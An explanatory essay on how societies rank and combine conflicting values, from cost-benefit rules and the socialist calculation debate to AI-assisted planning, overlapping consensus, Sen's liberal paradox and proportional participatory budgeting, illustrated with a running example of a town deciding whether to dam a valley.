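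In 1992 the federal government refused to approve Oregon's plan because, it said, the quality-of-life ratings could discriminate against disabled people. If the public rates life with a disability as worse, saving a disabled person's life gets a lower score. Oregon removed the ratings, won approval in 1993 and started the programme in 1994.

The commission had reason to move items by hand, because the draft had shown that people who couldn't have stated a rule for weighing dental care against saving lives could still recognise a bad trade when they saw one. However, dramatic conditions catch people's attention more easily than dull ones, so a list corrected this way may neglect treatments that do a lot of good but attract little notice.

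### Showing the outcomes side by side

A more systematic approach is to work out what each possible rule would do before choosing one. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes how Bertsimas and colleagues did this for donated livers in the United States. Sending livers farther gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but the organs spend longer without a blood supply and transport costs more. One possible rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance, but nobody knows the right penalty.

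Bertsimas and colleagues used historical records to simulate hundreds of rules. For each one they reported the total number of deaths, how much access varied between regions, how far livers travelled, and how ill the recipients were. They then identified the dominated rules, which do no better than some other rule on any measure and worse on at least one. With invented figures and only three measures, the results might look like this:

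| Rule | Deaths | Regional gap in access | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 20% | 150 miles |
| B | 960 | 12% | 300 miles |
| C | 980 | 15% | 320 miles |

Rule B beats rule C on every measure, so policymakers can reject C without deciding how many miles a life is worth. Choosing between A and B does require a judgement, which Bertsimas and colleagues left to policymakers.

Each rule still contains a number, such as the distance penalty, and produces a single ranking of patients when a liver becomes available. But policymakers can choose the number by looking at its consequences instead of deciding in the abstract how much distance matters. Oregon's commission chose its formula first and discovered its implications only after publishing the list.

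The method may not eliminate many rules. A rule that caused 500 more deaths but saved one mile of transport would be undominated, although hardly anyone would choose it. Adding more measures makes this problem worse, because each one gives a bad rule another chance to do better on something. Someone also has to decide what to measure. If the table leaves out patients' wishes, a rule that respects them may look dominated.

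### What the rules require now

British and American officials are supposed to consider benefits that they can't price. HM Treasury's 2026 guidance tells British officials to price what they can, count what they can't price, such as the number of species harmed, and describe the rest in words. It warns that survey answers are often biased or inconsistent, and allows officials to use them only when there is no robust evidence from people's behaviour. Officials also may not reject a project just because the ratio of its priced benefits to its costs is below some threshold. Even a project with a ratio below one can be good value if its unpriced benefits are large enough. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2022), which was in force during 2025, also allowed officials to consider factors they couldn't quantify.

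Officials can judge whether unpriced benefits are large enough to justify a project by calculating a switching value, the figure at which the decision would change. Suppose the reservoir would cost £12 million and bring £10 million in priced benefits, and the town has 4,000 households. The reservoir is worth building only if relief from the fear of another drought is worth at least £2 million, or an average of £500 per household. The council may be able to judge whether that is plausible without knowing the relief's exact value. This works less well if unpriced losses, such as the loss of the churchyard, fall on other people.

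US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1993, as Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. In 2025 President Trump extended central review of these regulations to historically independent agencies, according to *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's main guidance on the analysis, Circular A-4, dates from 2003. The Biden administration issued a new version in 2023 that added the option of income weights, according to *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025). The Trump administration withdrew that version in early 2025 and restored the 2003 one, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts. The restored circular warns that a total can mislead when important effects have no price, and recommends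 a test much like the switching value.

After decades of pricing the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped in January 2026. These pollutants are linked to asthma, heart disease and early death. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* quotes the agency's explanation that its old estimates often gave the public "a false sense of precision". The agency said it would keep quantifying emissions until it was confident enough in its models to price the benefits again (Carrier Management, 2026).

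This resembles Hausman's argument that having no number is better than having a bad one, but the argument is weaker here because researchers can study how pollution affects death rates and estimate what people will pay for safety from the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. The EPA also complained that its earlier figures lacked ranges, which is a reason to add ranges. Under the new approach, the analysis gives the cost of cleaner turbines in dollars and the pollution they avoid in tons, so readers have to work out how many lives each avoided ton saves.

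## Can a central planner obtain the knowledge that people's preferences contain?

A ministry planning a reservoir can look up the price of concrete because builders and cement works trade it. If the state owned every quarry, cement works and building firm, there would be no such price. Since 1920, in what is called the socialist calculation debate, economists have argued about whether a government in that position could still give people what they want. Much of the debate concerns what a planner can know.

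### Planning in physical units

The Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath thought a planner could do without prices. He had headed a section of Austria's war ministry during the First World War, and he believed officials could direct goods towards people's needs in peacetime much as they had towards military goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Economy*, Neurath denied that anyone could measure pleasure in units, even within one person's life. He rejected money and hours of labour as common measures of value.

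Under Neurath's scheme, planners would draw up several complete plans for the economy and describe the life each would give people, including what they ate, how they were housed, how often they fell ill, and how much time they spent walking or enjoying art. People would then judge directly which life they preferred. If they couldn't decide, he thought tossing a coin was better than relying on a bad theory.

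This is a sensible way to choose between ways of life, but it is little help to an engineer. Suppose a region has chosen the plan with a reservoir, and two dam designs would hold the same amount of water.

| Design | Steel | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 tons | 200 worker-years |
| B | 4,000 tons | 500 worker-years |

Design A uses 5,000 more tons of steel and saves 300 years of work. Whether that is wasteful depends on what else people could do with the steel and the time, which the table doesn't show.

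### Prices for machines

The economist Ludwig von Mises raised this problem against Neurath and other socialists. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), he conceded that people in a socialist state could still trade consumer goods. A teetotaller could swap his beer ration for something he likes, for example, so beer could have a price. Mises also accepted that planners could decide they would rather have 1,000 hectolitres of wine than 500 of oil. But he argued that the state would own all the steel, turbines and factories and never trade them, so they would have no prices, and planners could not work out the cheapest way to produce anything complicated.

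With prices, choosing between the dam designs is easy. If steel costs £1,000 a ton and a year of work costs £30,000, design A costs £15 million and design B costs £19 million. If shipyards bid the price of steel up to £3,000, design A costs £33 million and design B costs £27 million. The builder switches to design B, and the steel she saves can go to the shipyards, though she may never have heard of them.

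Mises knew that prices don't capture everything people value. His example was a waterworks that would spoil a waterfall. An investor could count the tourists who would stop coming, but couldn't put a price on the lost beauty. Mises thought beauty, health and honour were rational reasons for a decision, and that they didn't need prices because people can judge them directly. He wrote that once we see clearly how highly we value them, nothing can stop us from giving them due weight in our decisions.

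This is too quick, because the walkers who can't choose between solitude and birds do not see clearly how highly they value either. Even if they did, the town would still have to combine their judgement with the parents' and the well-owners'. Mises showed why a planner needs prices to choose the means, but he said very little about how a community should settle its ends. In *Calculation in Kind and Substantive Rationality*, Uebel (2018) concludes that Neurath's method fails as formal accounting for a complex industrial economy but remains indispensable for other kinds of assessment.

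### Lange's planning board

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied to Mises in 1936. The Italian economist Enrico Barone had already shown that the right prices for a planned economy are the solution to a system of equations, although he thought that nobody could solve it in practice. Lange proposed to find the prices by trial and error. In a 1990 introduction to Mises's essay, the economist Jacek Kochanowicz describes the scheme, which works roughly as follows:

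1. People buy consumer goods in ordinary shops.
2. A Central Planning Board announces a price for every input, such as steel.
3. The board tells managers to use the cheapest combination of inputs, and to expand production until the cost of one more unit equals its price.
4. If managers order more steel than the mills produce, the board raises the price. If steel piles up, the board lowers it.

Suppose the mills make 100,000 tons of steel a year. Managers order 130,000 tons at £1,000 a ton and 90,000 tons at £1,500. The board then tries a price in between, without needing to know what anybody wants the steel for.

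Lange was grateful to Mises for making socialists face the problem of economic calculation. By 1967, Lange thought a computer could solve the equations, and he described the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024) quotes this remark in its review of newer planning proposals.

### Hayek and the man on the spot

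The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek thought this answer missed the difficulty. If a planner knew everyone's preferences, every resource and every way of using it, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. But no single mind has all this information. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the examples of a shipper who knows which steamers are about to sail half empty and an estate agent who knows of opportunities that will soon be gone. A ministry that collected such facts would often receive them too late. It would also have to turn them into statistics, which lump together things that differ in quality or location, and those differences may be crucial to a decision.

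Hayek's best-known example is tin. Suppose someone finds a new use for it, or a mine closes. The price rises, so people who use tin use less and look for substitutes. The substitutes become more expensive, so the people who use them adjust too. Tens of thousands of people use less tin, although hardly any of them know why it has become scarce.

Hayek's argument doesn't completely rule out Lange's planning board, because the board also announces prices. But the board can only reprice broad categories such as "steel" every so often, whereas the market price of a particular girder in a particular yard can change within hours.

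Later economists in Hayek's tradition emphasize tacit knowledge, a term that doesn't appear in his 1945 essay. Much of the knowledge he describes can be put into words. A shipper, for example, could telephone the ministry to report empty space in a hold. But a foreman who can hear that a pump is about to fail may be unable to explain to the ministry what he hears. Preferences can also be tacit. A walker may know at once that a new path is in the wrong place without being able to say where it should go.

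### Computing the plan

A planner therefore faces three obstacles: the plan is hard to compute, the data for it is hard to collect, and some of that data may not exist until people choose.

Computing looks like the least permanent of these obstacles. The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko once joked that computers would need 30,000 years to finish a complete and consistent plan for the following year. In 2019 the computer scientist Paul Cockshott projected that a modern supercomputer could plan five years of production for 200 million products in 22 minutes. The algorithm makes a large difference. When the number of products doubles, a standard method takes about eight times as long, while Cockshott's takes only slightly more than twice as long.

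Dapprich and Greenwood note that researchers had only run these programs on small test economies. Dapprich's own model also plans for whole sectors instead of individual firms, which leaves out the detail that Hayek cared about. In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela (2023) argue that computation can't replace the discoveries people make by competing in a market. They also object that planning models assume planners already know which production methods are economical. Dapprich's program does answer this second objection, because it can start with a long list of possible methods, including both dams, and pick out the economical ones.

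The program also calculates shadow prices, which measure how much more the plan would achieve with one more unit of an input. If an extra ton of steel would let the plan deliver a tenth of a house more, that tenth is the steel's shadow price. Dapprich and Greenwood suggest that a local manager could combine these prices with what she knows about her own site, much as Hayek's tin users do with market prices.

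However, a shadow price depends on the goals that someone has given the program. If those goals include houses but not wild valleys, flooding a valley has no shadow price. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* states that it does not cover how planners arrive at the required outputs.

### Getting honest answers

Even when people could report what they know, they may have no reason to report it truthfully. The economist Leonid Hurwicz made this central to the study of economic systems in the 1970s. A factory manager who can make 100 turbines will get a lower target if he says he can make only 80. Lange's board tells managers to minimize costs, but often only the manager knows the minimum, and Hayek asked who would stop him from cheating. Badly chosen rewards can make things worse. Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist, recalls in a foreword to Mises's essay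 that Soviet planners set a firm's profit as a percentage of its costs, so firms earned more by spending more.

In markets, too, people can gain by misstating what they want. A company that buys half the world's tin, for example, can pretend to want less and push the price down. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that even when people are only trading goods they own, no procedure can always produce an efficient result, leave everyone at least as well off as before, and make honesty each person's best policy.

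A household buying bread can gain almost nothing by misstating what it wants, because if it pretends not to want bread, it goes without. A town reservoir is different, because once it is built, everyone on the water main benefits, whatever they said beforehand. A resident whose tax depends on how much she says the reservoir is worth to her can name a low figure and still drink the water. If her tax doesn't depend on her answer, she can exaggerate without paying more. The problem remains in a larger town, since each answer has even less effect on whether the town builds the reservoir.

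### Data that don't exist yet

The most ambitious argument against planning is that much of the knowledge planners need doesn't exist for them to collect. The strongest version, in *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014), is that people cannot create the practical information that coordinates an economy without private ownership of the means of production and the freedom to start businesses. Nobody knows how cheaply someone could build a dam until rival builders try to undercut each other. A family may not know whether it would give up a holiday for a bigger kitchen until it has to decide.

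Socialists can accept part of this argument by letting people choose. In one scheme that Dapprich and Greenwood describe, people receive tokens to spend in shops. If apples sell out, the planners raise their price in tokens, and if apples rot on the shelves, they lower it. If the price is high relative to the cost of growing apples, the next plan includes more of them. The planners thus get information about apples from people's real choices, without private ownership of orchards.

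The scheme assumes that people will want roughly the same things in the near future as they did recently. Dapprich and Greenwood mention machine learning as a way to improve forecasts of demand. They also admit that such proposals leave open what would motivate anyone to invent a better way of growing apples.

The economist Robert Murphy goes too far in arguing that central planners would have to consider infinitely many possible products, including holidays on Mars. Allin Cottrell and his colleagues replied that a market doesn't do this either, because a finite number of entrepreneurs each consider a finite number of ideas.

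### What prices leave out

Prices combine people's preferences into a decision about who gets what, so a market is an aggregation rule too. The economist Takashi Negishi proved in 1960 that, under textbook conditions, a competitive market maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the utility she would get from an extra pound.

The preferences of the rich get more weight in market prices, as they do when a cost-benefit analysis simply adds up what people would pay. If someone has no money, his wish for a warm room does not affect the price of fuel.

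Giving everyone equal tokens, instead of letting people spend what they earn and own, would change the weights but not remove them. An equal allowance still leaves a disabled person with less for everything else if she has to spend half of it on equipment others don't need. Socialists disagree about how to distribute purchasing power, as Dapprich and Greenwood acknowledge.

Prices are also a poor guide to how much people want public goods such as clean air, because people can enjoy these goods without paying and each does best to let others pay. Things that nobody trades, like Mises's waterfall, have no price, so governments have turned to surveys of willingness to pay.

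Less obviously, a price also omits the reason for it. Hayek thought it a great advantage that tin users don't need to know why tin has become scarce. This is true if they are only deciding how much to buy. But a citizen might gladly use less tin so that hospitals can have it, and object to using less so that a neighbouring country can build bombs. The price rises by the same amount in both cases, so she can't tell from it whether to protest. Hodgson argues in *Some Limitations of the Socialist Calculation Debate* that the emphasis on knowledge, which economists usually treat as an argument for markets, also implies some limits to them.

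### A model of who should decide

Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to people with local knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask whether this still holds if AI can acquire that knowledge. Their model has a head office and two local managers, who might each run a café. Before the cafés open, everyone puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and afterwards they share the proceeds. Because each person gets only part of the benefit of her own effort, everyone tends to do too little. The better form of ownership is the one that leads them to do more.

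Two numbers matter most:

- The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more a person's extra effort is worth when someone directs both cafés together. It is at least 1. If joint direction doubles the value of the effort, λ is 2.
- Local autonomy, α, is the share of the value of her extra effort that a manager could still get if she ran her own café without the head office. It lies between 0 and 1.

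The model divides the proceeds according to the Shapley value, which gives each of the three parties what she would add, on average, if they arrived in random order. A manager arrives last in a third of the orders. In a sixth, she arrives after the head office but before the other manager. In the remaining half, she arrives before the head office and can do only what she could do alone.

Let G be the value of a little more effort by a manager when all three work together, and let m be its value when she works with the head office and only her own café. Her reward for that effort is then:

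- G/3 + λm/6 if the head office owns both cafés. Alone she has no café, so the half of cases in which she arrives before the head office adds nothing.
- G/3 + m/6 + αm/2 if each manager owns her café.

Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λm/6 is greater than m/6 + αm/2. Multiplying both sides by 6 and dividing by m gives

λ > 1 + 3α

The head office's own incentive is also stronger when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better overall whenever this condition holds. λ has to exceed 1.6 if managers could get 20% of the value on their own, and 3.4 if they could get 80%. Central ownership may still be better when λ is lower, because the head office's extra effort may outweigh the effort managers no longer make.

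Now suppose each café is useless without its manager's knowledge, and she can't pass that knowledge on. Under central ownership, when only one manager is present, nobody knows how to run the other café, so there is nothing to coordinate and her reward falls to G/3 + m/6. If she owns her café, she still gets that amount plus half of what her effort would bring in alone. The head office's incentive is the same under either form of ownership. Local ownership is therefore better however large λ is, which is Hayek's conclusion.

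AI changes the result if it can record what the manager knows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe systems that learn from sales records, transcripts and the behaviour of skilled workers. Hayek's shopkeeper might once have been the only person who knew that a customer always bought peppermint ice cream, but a supermarket's head office can now find this in its data. The knowledge can then be transferred with the café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. The model can still favour local ownership if coordination adds little or managers do nearly as well alone.

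Another version of the model limits how many cafés the head office can keep track of. If there are N managers and it can handle K of them, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.4 if the head office can handle 50 of them, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. More computing power therefore makes the condition easier to meet.

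Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find some early signs of centralization. In the 1980s, the head office of the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These examples fit the model, but they aren't good evidence that an economy could do without markets. Mrs. Fields could look up the market price of flour, and its customers could buy cookies elsewhere. Mises had already pointed out that a state-owned company can calculate as long as a market economy surrounds it.

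The model is about production decisions and takes the value of the cafés' output as given. It might help a national water company decide whether local managers should run its reservoirs, but it can't help the town decide whether it wants a reservoir more than a wild valley, because that is a dispute about what counts as valuable output.

### Can AI replace choosing?

The economist Daron Acemoglu raised a different worry in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate. He argued that even if AI could do all the calculations a market does, concentrating so much power in a central authority would be dangerous. Stalin had enough information to prevent the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, but he used it to take as much grain as he could. A planner who knows what people want may still decide not to give it to them, and better AI predictions wouldn't prevent that. Acemoglu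 also thought that the companies building AI were centralizing information, so keeping decisions dispersed might now require more regulation.

Others deny that AI could have this knowledge. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a preprint on large AI models, argues that these models compress patterns from data that markets have produced, so they can search among known possibilities but can't discover new ones. It adds that only competitive bidding reveals what people give up when they use a resource one way instead of another, so the models would lack this information without a market. The preprint's analysis of 127 AI companies concerns which ones survive, so it doesn't test this claim about planning.

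The claim that a planner can't obtain this knowledge is weak for stable preferences. Once a woman has bought peppermint ice cream every Friday for ten years, the knowledge that she likes it exists and a computer can copy it, even though she and everyone else may not have been able to know this before she tasted it. A planner with her records could probably stock the right ice cream next Friday. Hayek himself thought economic problems arise only because things change. Researchers can measure how well AI predicts less routine choices.

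Purchase records have gaps. If the price of peppermint ice cream has hardly moved in ten years, a shopper's purchases don't show what she would do if it tripled. Some economists hold that people's valuations are only rankings they make at the moment of choice, a position that *Reply and counter-reply* identifies as one of the deeper issues in the debate. If so, there is no stored valuation for the planner to find. But her rankings may still be regular enough to predict, and the planner could change the price in a few shops to see how purchases change.

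Supplies can also change while preferences stay stable. When a tin mine closes, a planner who knew both how people trade off different products and every way of making those products could calculate a new shadow price for tin. The planner is more likely to lack knowledge of production than of preferences, because even a factory's engineers may not know how little tin they can manage with until they have to try. So the critics' argument seems stronger for production methods than for settled tastes.

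The argument is also stronger for new preferences. Nobody wanted a television before someone invented it, and Lange himself accepted that investment often creates the wants it then satisfies. An AI model could guess which inventions people will like, as entrepreneurs do. The market's advantage is that many people can bet on different guesses and customers decide who was right. A planner could also put new products in shops and watch what sells, but if one board decides which products get a trial, customers can't judge the ideas it turns down. This supports letting many people experiment and letting customers choose, but it doesn't prove that every experiment requires private ownership.

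The valley is a harder case than ice cream or television. No resident has ever had to choose whether to lose it, so there are no records to learn from, and some residents may not have a settled preference to predict. If only choosing creates this knowledge, the market can't supply it either, because residents can't each buy a different future for the same valley. The council could close the footpaths for a summer so that walkers could learn how much they would miss them, but it can't temporarily flood the churchyard to let residents learn the same about losing it.

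## Can people with different values pursue shared goals without a common ranking?

People with different values can often pursue shared goals, because they can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Suppose the town's water mains leak a third of the water they carry. The well-owners want the leaks fixed because they fear another drought. The walkers and the parents want them fixed because a town that wastes less water has less need of a dam in the valley, which the walkers want to keep wild and the parents want to use for houses. All three groups can vote for the repairs without deciding how much wildness or housing a secure water supply is worth.

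### Agreeing for different reasons

The philosopher John Rawls (1987) argued in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* that citizens of a free country will always disagree about religion and the purpose of life, and that only an oppressive state could make them agree. He called their ideas of a good life incommensurable, by which he meant only that citizens have no agreed way to weigh these ideas against each other when settling questions of justice.

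Rawls hoped that people with different values could still agree on principles of justice for their main institutions. In an overlapping consensus, people with opposing religions and philosophies accept the same principles, each for their own moral reasons. In his example, one group belongs to a religion that teaches toleration, and another follows a liberal philosophy such as Immanuel Kant's or John Stuart Mill's. A third group has no wider doctrine but thinks that political values such as liberty normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

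Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe had no such consensus. Both thought that rulers should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy, so any toleration between them was only a truce, which Rawls called a modus vivendi. His test is whether each side would still support the principle if that side became dominant. Residents would fail this test if they accepted majority votes only until they could get their way without voting.

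An overlapping consensus might give every resident a vote and a fair hearing, but it won't settle whether the town should flood the valley. It may also exclude some common views. Rawls doubted that people who want to maximize total welfare could reliably belong to it, because restricting a few people's liberties might sometimes raise the total.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, describes how people can agree on something without agreeing on the theory behind it. They may agree on an abstract phrase, such as "freedom of speech", but disagree about what it covers, or agree on a particular practice but disagree about the principle that justifies it.

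The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 shows both the strength and the weakness of agreements between people with different values. The Senate passed its version by 92 votes to 0. People could support the law because they thought species had a right to exist, because God had made them, or because a rare plant might contain a useful drug. But in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act prohibited the government from finishing the nearly complete Tellico Dam in Tennessee, because it threatened the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. Supporters of the Act now had to say how much a species was worth. Congress set up a committee that could grant exemptions, and the committee refused one for the dam. In 1979 Congress exempted the dam anyway, and the reservoir flooded the valley, including its farms and Cherokee burial grounds. The agreement had only postponed the argument over what a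 species was worth, but Congress kept the rest of the Act, which still protects species even though their defenders disagree about why they matter.

### When a group has to give reasons

Courts and councils often have to explain their decisions, so it matters when people agree for different reasons. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. The three agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and the loss of pay is bearable.

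| Employee | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three oppose the sacrifice, each for a different reason. But if the company publishes the majority's answer to every question, it will say that the danger is serious, the guard would work, and everyone can afford the sacrifice, but that it won't buy the guard. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A group can follow the majority's view on each question or hold a consistent set of views, but it can't always do both.

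They also proved that switching to another voting rule won't help. Suppose a defendant is liable only if he had a valid contract and broke it. One judge thinks he had a contract but kept it, another thinks he did what a contract would have forbidden but never had a valid one, and the third thinks he had one and broke it. Each of these three statements then has two supporters:

- The contract was valid.
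- The defendant's conduct was a breach.
- The defendant is not liable.

A rule that treats all judges alike and all statements alike must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction. If the court must answer every question, rejecting them is also a contradiction, because it means declaring that there was no valid contract and that the defendant is liable. The theorem resembles Arrow's but applies to connected judgements instead of rankings.

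The court could vote only on the contract and the breach and deduce the verdict, which would make the defendant liable. Or it could vote only on the verdict, which would clear him. Whoever chooses the procedure can therefore choose the result, as the mayor could by setting the order of the votes on the valley. The court could instead accept only statements that more than two thirds of the judges support. Fewer than a third of the judges would then reject any accepted statement, so with three statements, at least one judge must accept every statement the court does, and those statements can't contradict each other. But this court would accept none of the three, so it would reach no verdict.

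Voting on the premises makes sense for a court, because later defendants need to know what the law requires. It makes much less sense for the employees, who would lose their pay rise for a guard none of them wants to buy. A group that doesn't need to publish its reasons can act on its members' agreement.

### Leaving some choices to individuals

People can also avoid a common ranking by leaving some matters to individuals. A town doesn't need to aggregate preferences about which side a resident should sleep on. But in 1970 Sen proved that even very small protections for individual choice can conflict with the Pareto principle.

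Sen's example concerns two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd wants to read it, but would rather Prude had to.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
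| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If each person may decide for himself whether to read the book, society must rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it", and "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both people prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the Pareto principle requires society to do the same, which creates a cycle. Sen proved that no rule can handle every possible set of individual rankings, satisfy the Pareto principle, and let at least two people each decide one pair of options for themselves. This result is known as the liberal paradox.

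The economists Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham objected that liberalism doesn't protect choices that affect other people's welfare, and Prude minds what Lewd reads. Sen (1971), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, replied that a freedom that lasts only until somebody objects is an "empty box". It would add no protection beyond the Pareto principle, and people mainly need a right to read a book when others want to stop them.

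A more promising reply is that people can trade their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would prefer this to Lewd reading it. Gibbard worked out a version of individual rights that allows such deals and is compatible with the Pareto principle. But someone would have to check that Prude reads the book and that Lewd doesn't buy another copy. Enforcing the deal could easily invade the privacy the rights were supposed to protect.

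Nozick proposed keeping rights out of the ranking. People first exercise their rights, and society then chooses among the remaining possibilities. Under this rule, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, even though both would prefer the reverse. Constitutions protect reading in roughly this way, and Nozick's proposal seems the best reply for policy. But it accepts Sen's conclusion that rights can lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than an alternative.

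Sen's paradox arises only when people have preferences about each other's private choices. Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on the rule for combining preferences than on people learning to respect each other's choices. According to the science site Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the paradox can still arise when the theory allows people to see the same options differently, a change some philosophers had hoped would ease it.

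Individual rights are a poor way to decide about the valley. If the town gave every family a veto over moving its relatives' graves, one family could stop the reservoir and leave everyone else short of water.

### Dividing the decision

Sometimes a group can divide what it is arguing about. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes a fishery at Alanya, Turkey, where about a hundred fishers were competing for the best spots in the early 1970s, sometimes violently. Over roughly a decade, the local cooperative worked out a system by trial and error. Every September, the fishers list the usable spots, spaced far enough apart that one net doesn't block the next, and draw lots for them. Each boat moves one spot east every day until January, then one spot west every day after that, so everyone gets a turn at the best spots. The fishers enforce the system themselves, because anyone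 who finds a rival in his spot on a good day will complain.

The fishers never had to agree on who deserved the best spot, and no ministry had to learn where the fish were. This supports local control over shared resources, but it is weaker evidence about deep conflicts of value, because they all wanted fish.

Voters can divide a budget even when they want very different things. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities*, a 2026 paper on such elections, says proportional methods are meant to let each group decide how to spend a share of the budget that roughly matches its size.

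The Method of Equal Shares lets voters fund shared projects without a common ranking by giving each of them an equal part of the budget. According to *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023), the method then simulates supporters pooling their money to buy projects. It considers only projects that their supporters can afford, buys the one whose cost can be spread most evenly among its supporters, subtracts what each of them pays, and repeats.

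Suppose a city has 100 voters and a budget of 100, and every project costs 20. Sixty voters support all five proposed playgrounds, and the other 40 support all five proposed cycle paths. The usual method funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, so the city builds all five playgrounds and none of the minority's cycle paths.

Under equal shares, everyone starts with a budget of 1. A playground costs each of its 60 supporters 20/60, or a third, and a cycle path costs each of its 40 supporters 20/40, or a half.

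| Purchase | Each supporter pays | Left for each playground voter | Left for each cycle-path voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First playground | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Second playground | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Third playground | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| First cycle path | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Second cycle path | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The city builds three playgrounds and two cycle paths. To choose this mix, it assumes that everyone has an equal claim to the money, which is itself a value judgement. It doesn't need to find out whether a playground would please its supporters more than a cycle path would please theirs.

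In real elections, some supporters of a project may have already spent most of their share. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, on a website about the method, gives an example of a €60 project with five supporters. Three of them have only €10 left, so they pay €10 each and the other two pay €15 each.

Voters may also end up with money they can't use. If every cycle path cost 50, the 40 cyclists couldn't buy one, and 40 of the budget would remain unspent. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) found that the basic method spends only 45% of the budget on average in real elections. Cities therefore add a step. In one version, they rerun the method as if each voter had slightly more money, repeating this until the winning projects would cost more than the real budget, and then use the last affordable result.

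The Swiss city of Aarau used this version in June 2023 to spend 50,000 francs. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, 1,800 residents each distributed ten points among at least three of the 33 projects, and 17 won. The usual method would have funded only seven. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025) reports that the winning projects represented more parts of the city and a wider range of preferences, especially those of people under-represented in earlier votes. It also found that citizens preferred proportional methods.

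More winners isn't necessarily better, because 17 projects had to share the same money as seven. Equal shares may reject an expensive project with many supporters in favour of several cheap ones, and some residents might reasonably prefer one good swimming pool to ten benches. A better sign is how many voters get nothing they voted for. Wieliczka, in Poland, had used equal shares two months before Aarau, and an analysis of its "Green Million" vote found that the method greatly reduced the share of voters with no influence on the outcome and prevented the exclusion of projects from the south of the municipality. But such comparisons usually apply two methods to the same ballots, and people might have voted differently under the other method.

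### Decisions that can't be divided

The town can't give each group a third of the valley, because a dam across a third of a valley holds back no water. It could still settle several decisions together, for example by building the reservoir in this valley, houses on another site, and a footpath through a different valley. This may satisfy the parents if they mainly want houses, but not if they mainly want to keep the churchyard.

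A climate target is harder still because everyone shares the same atmosphere, even if 60% of people want to limit global warming to 1.5 °C and 40% would accept 3 °C. The Paris Agreement of 2015 set a shared goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C and left each country to decide how much to cut its own emissions. This allowed almost every country to join despite very different priorities, but their pledges have so far fallen short of the goal.

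A country needs one constitution. It can let regions run their own schools, but it must first decide which matters belong to the regions, and people who disagree about schools may disagree about that too. Similarly, a bill of rights can protect private choices only after someone has decided which choices are private.

Local control also works badly when a decision harms people outside the community. If the reservoir leaves farmers downstream without water, a unanimous vote in the town doesn't make that fair. The farmers could join the vote, but if they outnumber the residents, they could keep the river flowing while the town's wells run dry.

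### When people come to want what they have

Shared institutions can also change people's preferences. Rawls thought that people who first accept toleration as a truce might gradually come to value it for its own sake. A fisher who joined the Alanya scheme to avoid fights might come to see taking turns as fair. Such changes make cooperation easier but make people's later satisfaction harder to interpret.

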